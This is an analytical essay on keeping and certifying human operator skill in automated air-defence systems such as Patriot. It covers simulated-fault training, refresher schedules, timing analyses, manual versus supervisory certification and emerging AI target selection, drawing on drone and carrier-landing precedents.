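Manual periods also carry risks. A battery could use semi-automatic mode only when the threat from ballistic missiles was low or another battery was covering the same area. Each time the mode changes, someone could also forget which one the system is in, as may have happened when the F/A-18 was lost in 2003. Without a strict handover in which every crew member confirms the mode aloud, manual periods could cause the kind of accident they are meant to prevent.

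### Putting false faults on the live console

Software could instead insert a simulated track or fault into the picture during an ordinary shift. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screener that the image was false. At an air-defence console, this would test whoever was on duty, hours into a quiet watch, and also give the crew something to find.

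Someone may mistake an exercise for a real attack. In November 1979, data from a training scenario reached the live warning displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, and for several minutes they showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A false track on a Patriot screen could spread over the data link to other batteries that don't know about the exercise. The opposite error may be worse, because a crew that has seen twenty simulated faults may assume that a real one is simulated too.

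The software should keep simulated tracks off the data link, remove them as soon as a real threat appears, and make it impossible to launch at them. Blocking those launches is difficult on a weapon that is on alert, because the crew must still be able to fire at everything else. A safer first step would be to insert faults while another battery has the watch, though the crew would then know that a test was more likely.

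### Can a simulator prepare anyone for the rare case?

Hawley doubted that simulators could prepare crews for extreme situations, and thought that neither routine training nor long experience of supervising always builds the skills needed for them.

The Patriot software tests that departed from the script support his view, as do the results for pilots whose practice with puzzling instruments didn't help them with new faults. In the naval game, measures of ability, knowledge, motivation and skill at the end of training together accounted for 14% of the variation in scores on the familiar mission after the break. They accounted for only 6% on the new mission, which was not statistically significant. Skill at the course's missions was therefore a poor predictor of how well people coped with a different one.

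But the same experiment found that ten-minute videos improved performance on the new mission, so some preparation carries over to unfamiliar missions. The simulation does not have to be elaborate. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a set of desktop exercises built from unclassified material. Experienced Patriot soldiers described events that had forced them to make a decision, and the designers worked these into an imaginary air battle in the south-eastern United States. They did not try to copy the system's sensitive functions.

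Soldiers from an air-defence brigade at Fort Bragg tried the exercises and rated their own skills before and after. They reported significant improvement in six of the 11 areas. Graves and colleagues took this as a sign that training in judgement doesn't require a faithful copy of a classified system. But these are self-ratings collected soon after the training, and the pilots Gillen tested had rated themselves more highly than they performed. Testing whether the soldiers made better decisions months later would be much more convincing.

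Hawley himself wanted hands-on training with "tough cases", and crews can only practise on wrongly labelled aircraft in simulation. His objection therefore applies most strongly to simulators that repeat a few familiar scenarios. Crews can still practise checking labels against other evidence, which would help with many faults that no designer has foreseen.

### A schedule to start with, and its cost

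No force has published the skill-decay data needed to calculate these intervals. The schedule below is a first guess based on the closest evidence for each skill, and a force could adjust it as results from cold tests came in.

| Skill | Refresher | Starting interval | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying tracks without labels, and aborting | Half an hour on a simulator, with sound and mistaken engagements mixed together | Monthly | Soldiers forgot vehicle names within three weeks, and emergency procedures worsened badly after a month |
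| Working as a crew with equipment lost | Two hours, each person alone first and then the crew together | Every two months | Drone crews lost coordination after gaps of ten weeks or less, and solo practice first helped the oil-rig teams |
| Degraded-mode tasks that follow a manual | An hour on the equipment, with the manual | Every four months | Chaparral gunners lost little over that time |
| Handling unfamiliar situations | A ten-minute video of a bad decision and a better one | Weekly | Similar videos improved scores on a new mission in the naval game |

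This schedule takes each operator about 30 hours a year, or two and a half 12-hour shifts, a small share of the thousands of hours they work. Preparing and running the sessions is a larger burden. If a scenario loses its value after about three uses, as Hawley and Mares estimated, the 18 simulator sessions would require six new scenarios a year for each crew. Every session would also need an expert to run and debrief it.

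Readiness also limits the schedule. In a battery with only two control station crews, a two-hour session lengthens a 12-hour working day to 14 hours. Tired people learn less and supervise less well on their next shift. A third crew would solve this better than any change to the schedule, if the battery had enough people for one.

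## If a weapon is too fast to fight by hand, does recertifying manual skill mean anything?

Practice at identifying tracks and aborting engagements is useful only if operators have time to do these things in a real engagement, and against ballistic missiles they may not. Hawley spent years criticising the Army's trust in Patriot's automatic mode, but he still thought a crew needed something like that mode against a large salvo, because people who had to approve every shot could be overwhelmed.

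If a weapon is too fast to fight by hand, a force has three options for certification. It could keep testing manual skill, because machines fail and because doing a machine's work may teach people to judge it. It could instead test supervision, such as how well operators choose modes, set limits, spot anomalies and switch the weapon off. Or it could admit that nobody can intervene in time and build the limits into the weapon's design and deployment, since a certificate would then only make the operator easier to blame.

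### Seconds available and seconds needed

A rough way to tell whether a skill can matter is to compare the time available with the time the crew needs. The time available runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when a person can still change the outcome. The time needed is how long the crew takes to notice that sign, diagnose the problem, decide and act.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unidentified aircraft flies towards a battery at 250 metres a second. The radar detects it at 100 kilometres, and the crew must fire before it comes within 40 kilometres, which gives them 240 seconds to decide. If they fire, the interceptor takes 40 seconds to arrive, and they can abort it during the first 35. For a ballistic missile, suppose the crew has 20 seconds to fire and then 15 to abort.

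| Task | Available | Notice | Diagnose | Decide | Act | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: identify without the label | 240 | 20 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 150 | Passes by 90 |
| Aircraft: abort in flight | 35 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 40 | Fails by 5 |
| Ballistic missile: identify without the label | 20 | 5 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 50 | Fails by 30 |
| Ballistic missile: abort in flight | 15 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 40 | Fails by 25 |
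| Either: leave automatic mode after one false track, before the next | 600 | 60 | 240 | 120 | 20 | 440 | Passes by 160 |

A crew that worked twice as fast would still be too slow for either ballistic-missile task. But a crew does have time to realise the weapon has fired at a false track and change the mode before another false track appears ten minutes later. Changing the mode protects the next friendly aircraft, but not the one the first missile may hit.

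Practice helps most when a crew's average time is close to the time available. Suppose the crew's times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight seconds. A crew that averages 40 seconds will abort the shot at the aircraft in time about 27% of the time. If practice cuts its average to 30 seconds, it will succeed about 73% of the time. The same ten-second improvement in identifying the ballistic missile raises the chance of success from about one in 11,000 to one in 160. A crew identifying the lone aircraft can become much slower and still finish in time, but it needs to stay as accurate.

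The time available also depends on where the battery is and what else is happening. If another radar gave 40 seconds' more warning of the ballistic missile, the crew would have 60 seconds for a 50-second task, so a force may gain more by adding a sensor than by adding training. If two unidentified aircraft arrived together, a crew that handled them one at a time would need 300 seconds and have only 240, so a crew that can intervene on a quiet day may be unable to during a raid.

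Enough time doesn't guarantee a good decision. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and wrongly chose to fire.

### The case for keeping manual skill

Hawley concluded from his years with Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The crew may still have to approve each shot, but their approval adds nothing if they can't judge whether the system has labeled the target correctly. By this argument, a force that lets manual skill fade gives up human control without deciding to.

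*Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'* (Sheftick, 2019) reported that the U.S. Army's artillery school had begun to reduce its teaching of manual gunnery about a decade earlier, but had restored the emphasis because of the threat of cyberattacks. The Army's version of the story adds that the Army raised its performance standards for manual gunnery and degraded operations, so the change went beyond the classroom.

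The Navy went through something similar with celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Navy's university training corps stopped teaching it in 2000 and the Naval Academy in 2006, and that the Academy brought it back in 2015. Military Times (2015) instead reported that the Academy dropped the full class in the late 1990s and that the Navy ended fleet training in 2006. An Academy instructor told the paper that the trouble with relying on computers was that "there's no backup". The Coast Guard Academy also dropped the subject, from 2005 to 2008, and later restored it, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

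The Naval Academy restored much less training than it had cut. Midshipmen got three hours of familiarisation inside an existing course, with slides, homework and tests. Nearly 600 of them also encountered the subject on summer cruises. That is enough to learn what the method involves, but probably not enough for an officer to rely on it several years later.

Both fallbacks also have advantages that an air-defence operator often lacks. A ship in mid-ocean has hours to work out its position, and a gun crew that aims by hand is slower but still useful. Neither fallback would help against a target that arrives in 20 seconds. A sextant works without satellites, whereas an operator who identifies a track by hand may be using the same faulty radar picture that caused the machine's error. He needs a voice radio or another sensor for a real backup. These precedents therefore support keeping manual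 skill for slow aircraft and some degraded-mode work, but they offer little evidence about ballistic missiles.

The other reason to keep manual skill is that it teaches people to judge the machine. Staff Sergeant Chad Payne, who taught fire control at the artillery school, told Sheftick that soldiers who don't understand the chart won't understand what the automated system is doing for them. Hawley also thought operators need deep knowledge of how the control algorithms behave. But an operator might learn to judge the machine more quickly by studying its past mistakes than by doing its job. An army could find out by giving one group of trainees 20 hours of unaided identification and another group 20 hours on the system's known errors, then testing both on mislabelled tracks.

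### The case for certifying supervision instead

Certifying supervision would require a definition of the skill, and Drzymala and colleagues wrote one for air defence. Their definition requires the operator to understand how the mission, the system's settings and his own role fit together. He must also set the system to suit the mission, interpret its data correctly, respond appropriately, and adapt when conditions change.

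An examiner could test much of this without surprising the crew. He might tell them that 12 friendly jets will return through their sector within the hour and that a missile attack is likely. The crew would choose a mode, decide which launchers to hold on standby, and say what would change their plan. These choices take minutes and the crew has an hour, so they pass the time test even for a battery that faces ballistic missiles. A crew could also make 20 such plans in a day, so the examiner would collect enough results far sooner than with unannounced aborts.

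The US Air Force already certifies crews of the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone, in a similar skill. Creech Air Force Base's *SLR* explains that a pilot can land a Reaper by hand only over a direct radio link, because the satellite link has too much delay. Practice could not overcome that delay. The Air Force used to rely on crews near the runway, and Aviation Week's *In Reversal, USAF Plans Automatic Takeoffs, Landings For Reapers* linked its move to automation to problems in training and keeping drone pilots. Its operational testers landed a Reaper automatically in February 2021, and Rio Rosado (2021) wrote in *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test* that this would reduce the need for hand-flown landings.

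Convenience also drove the change. Sending Reapers to another base used to take about 55 maintainers plus ground stations and now takes ten people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*.

The U.S. Air Force kept manual landing for some crews but not others. The table shows the rules in its *MQ-9—Aircrew Training* (2023).

| Rule | Crews that land over a direct radio link | Crews that land only by satellite |
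|---|---|---|
| Manual landing | Every 30 days, or 45 if experienced | Not required |
| Automatic landing | The same intervals, if certified for it | Every 45 days, or 60 if experienced |
| Making up a short lapse | With an instructor; a manual landing must normally be a real one | With an instructor, in the air or in a simulator |
| Lapse of 180 days or more | Retraining and a flight evaluation | Retraining, and a flight certification if applicable |

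Satellite crews train to supervise the landing. They learn when to abandon an approach, what the drone will do if the link fails, how malfunctions limit the automatic system, and how to check a runway defined from imagery. All these intervals are much shorter than the 180 days the Army's old manual allowed between Patriot's Table VIII certifications.

The comparison with air defence is limited because crews land drones often, can see at once how each landing went, and have nobody on board if it goes badly. An air defence supervisor who approves a wrong label may never find out unless the missile hits a friendly aircraft. So the Reaper rules show that a service can split a qualification in two, but they are poor evidence that supervisors catch rare errors.

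In 2016 the US Navy introduced carrier-landing software that separates three adjustments a pilot makes on the way down, so that correcting one disturbs the others less (Air Force Times, 2025). The pilot still flies the aircraft, so the change was smaller than it is sometimes taken to be. The U.S. Naval Institute contrasts this software with automatic carrier landing, which the Navy first achieved at sea in 1957 but which can't bring jets aboard quickly enough.

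In 2017 an officer said young pilots still had to learn to land on carriers manually because the landing software had no full backup if something broke. He expected the requirement to change once the software had one, according to *New Carrier Landing Tech Wows Pilots on First Deployment* (2017). By 2021 a new version could help a pilot land on one engine, according to NAVAIR's *Navy’s latest flight control technology sustains safety in the skies* (2021). USNI News reported in *Navy Brings ‘Precision Landing Mode’ Carrier Landing Assist Tool* (2021) that new fighter pilots practising aboard the USS Gerald R. Ford that year made about 40 passes in a day with few misses.

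The Navy ran its last carrier qualification for student fighter pilots in March 2025, according to TWZ's *Carrier Qualifications Axed From Graduation Requirements For New Navy Fighter Pilots*. Students must still practise carrier-style landings ashore before they graduate, but they now qualify at sea only after joining their next squadron. The Navy attributed the change to better technology and the need to get pilots to the fleet faster.

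An experienced fighter pilot told TWZ in 2020 that qualifying at sea also teaches pilots to handle the stress and communications around a carrier. Executives at Sierra Nevada Corporation argued that muscle memory saves lives on a bad night, though their company hopes to sell the Navy a trainer built for such practice. Pilots may need to practise approaches in the next trainer only as far as the wave-off, the signal to abandon a landing, according to Sandboxx's *The Navy’s plan for its next trainer jet*.

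The Navy at least has data to check its decision. Panella and Roberts write that the officers who guide pilots aboard are analysing past landings to learn how the skill develops and decays.

The 2017 condition works well for equipment that breaks. If an automatic function keeps working after any likely failure, the manual version matters less. But the condition isn't sufficient for air defence, because a system with nothing broken can mislabel a track, and a spare computer running the same software would mislabel it too.

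Certifying supervision also assumes that supervisors can use the skills being tested. Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, so a crew could pass a well-designed test in setting limits but be able to set very few of them on watch.

### The case for putting the limits into the design

Hawley was also no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people overseeing a nearly autonomous weapon, and he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated system. American policy required "positive human control", which he said nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials claimed to meet the requirement with little more than a "warm body" at the console.

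He called the result the "dangerous middle ground", a phrase he took from Norman. The machine is too unreliable to leave alone, and the person is too far removed from its work to correct it in time. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that a complacent or inattentive supervisor gives only "the illusion of human judgment".

If a certificate records that an operator can abort a mistaken engagement, his failure to do so can look like a personal lapse, even if he had 15 seconds for a 40-second task. The clearest example in air defence is the reprimand that an Army board recommended for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. It is only one example, and the same board also blamed the training. In the Gettysburg case, the fleet commander accepted part of the blame. It is plausible that certificates shift blame downwards, but the record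 doesn't show that this happens regularly.

Igor Cherepinsky, who ran autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, said that when designers don't know how to do something, they hand control back to a person who may have "zero chance of success". Breaking Defense gave the example of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The airspeed sensors froze, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the sea, killing 228 people. Cherepinsky wanted automation that stays on, watches the pilot, and returns a task only when the pilot is ready for it. That might work in a helicopter, but in a missile battery there is seldom time to wait until the operator is ready.

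For a battery, design limits would have to take effect before the engagement starts. Software could refuse to engage anything inside a corridor reserved for returning aircraft, or drop out of automatic mode after an hour unless an officer renewed it. A commander could keep automatic mode off while friendly aircraft were nearby and no missile attack seemed likely. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argued that accountability can't rest on an operator's last click under fire. It proposed that, for each type of mission, armed forces write down where humans fit into the decision, why, and what risks they are accepting.

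Built-in limits can fail too. The batteries in the F/A-18 shootdown were in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles, which is a sensible limit, but a false track met that condition. Someone also has to know enough about identifying aircraft to set the limits well. Hawley complained that the Pentagon usually fixes a system's requirements at the start and leaves most testing until the design is nearly finished, when it is too late to change much. If the force still has experienced operators, they could help earlier in the design.

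A force that accepts this argument could make its certificates more accurate by listing the engagements in which the crew is not expected to intervene and naming the commander who decided to run the weapon automatically in those conditions. Operators would then be held responsible only for what they had time to do.

### When a trained classifier supplies the label

Patriot's older software sorts tracks largely by things an operator can also see, such as speed, height and path. Software trained on examples to recognise targets may rely on patterns in the radar signal that no person can perceive. If it labels a track hostile and the operator disagrees, he can't check how it reached that label and find the mistake.

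An operator's own skill is still useful as a check on the machine. Suppose that the classifier is wrong about one track in 100, that an operator working without it is wrong about one in ten, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 10.8% of tracks, and the operator will be right in only one disagreement in 12, so overruling the machine every time would add far more errors than it corrected. But those disagreements include 90% of the machine's errors, and the crew would have a chance to catch them if it treated each disagreement as a reason to make a radio call or consult another sensor.

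If the operator's skill decays until he is wrong one time in four, he and the machine will disagree on about a quarter of all tracks. He will be right in one disagreement in 34, and the disagreements will include only 75% of the machine's errors. The crew would do more than twice as much checking as before to find fewer mistakes, and would probably soon stop bothering. Manual skill is therefore worth refreshing even when the machine is much better than the person, provided that the crew has time to check, which it doesn't against ballistic missiles.

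Software updates can also make a certificate in supervising the classifier out of date, because an update can change overnight when the classifier should be trusted. A certificate in unaided identification stays valid, since aircraft fly much the same way after an update. If a force updated its classifier every month and certified crews every 180 days, a crew could be working with software six versions newer than the one it had trained on.

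The Air Force's Reaper manual has a rule for major software changes that could be adapted for classifiers. The engineers responsible for the change usually train a first group of instructors, who then train the others. The operations group commander decides whether that first group needs a certification or a full check flight, and may also require a written exam if emergency procedures have changed. For a classifier, the force could run the old and new versions on the same recorded tracks and show crews every case where the labels differ. If there were many, the crews would certify again.

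A refresher does little for recruits who arrive after the change and never learn the manual skill. Student carrier pilots still learn in the T-45, which lacks the landing software, but the Navy plans to replace that trainer. Some Reaper crews may already have missed learning to land by hand, since those who land only by satellite never have to do it.

An air-defence force could follow the Reaper rules and keep unaided identification as a specialism, practised constantly by one or two people in each battalion. That would be much cheaper than training everyone. But the specialist might be asleep when the bad label appeared, or the battery might be cut off from its battalion.

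### Letting machines choose targets

In June 2026, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* summarised a Financial Times report that British defence officials were considering lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were debating similar changes. A senior American special operations officer urged care to ensure that AI delivers violence only where the force intends it.

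The official was arguing about keeping up with an enemy, not about whether human judgement improves the result, which depends on the kind of engagement. The Cipher Brief piece described Ukraine's Octopus, an interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. In a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than it prevented. American policy already allows supervised weapons of this kind for urgent defence.

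Jamming also takes the decision away from people. Semafor reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to the operator. An operator can't abort an attack by a drone he can't reach, however well he has kept that skill. Any useful human decision, such as where the drone may look for targets and for how long, has to come before launch.

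Choosing targets in advance is different because people usually have time to review them. Avengers, a Ukrainian system that searches drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy targets a week, and people still validate them. The Cipher Brief piece raised the concern that exhausted analysts would end up approving whatever the software found. At 12,000 a week, a target appears about every 50 seconds around the clock, which is too fast for one analyst. But if a proper review took five minutes, all 12,000 would take 1,000 hours, the weekly work of 25 people on 40-hour weeks. Ukraine is desperately short of soldiers and may not be able to spare 25 trained analysts, but the job itself is slow enough for people to do.

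If Britain drops the requirement, fewer of its operators will practise choosing targets, and the skill may be hard to recover. According to Arneson's dates, the Naval Academy went nine years without teaching celestial navigation and could then add it back with three hours of an existing course. But learning to tell friend from threat takes many rounds of practice, and after nine years most of the people able to teach it would have moved on.
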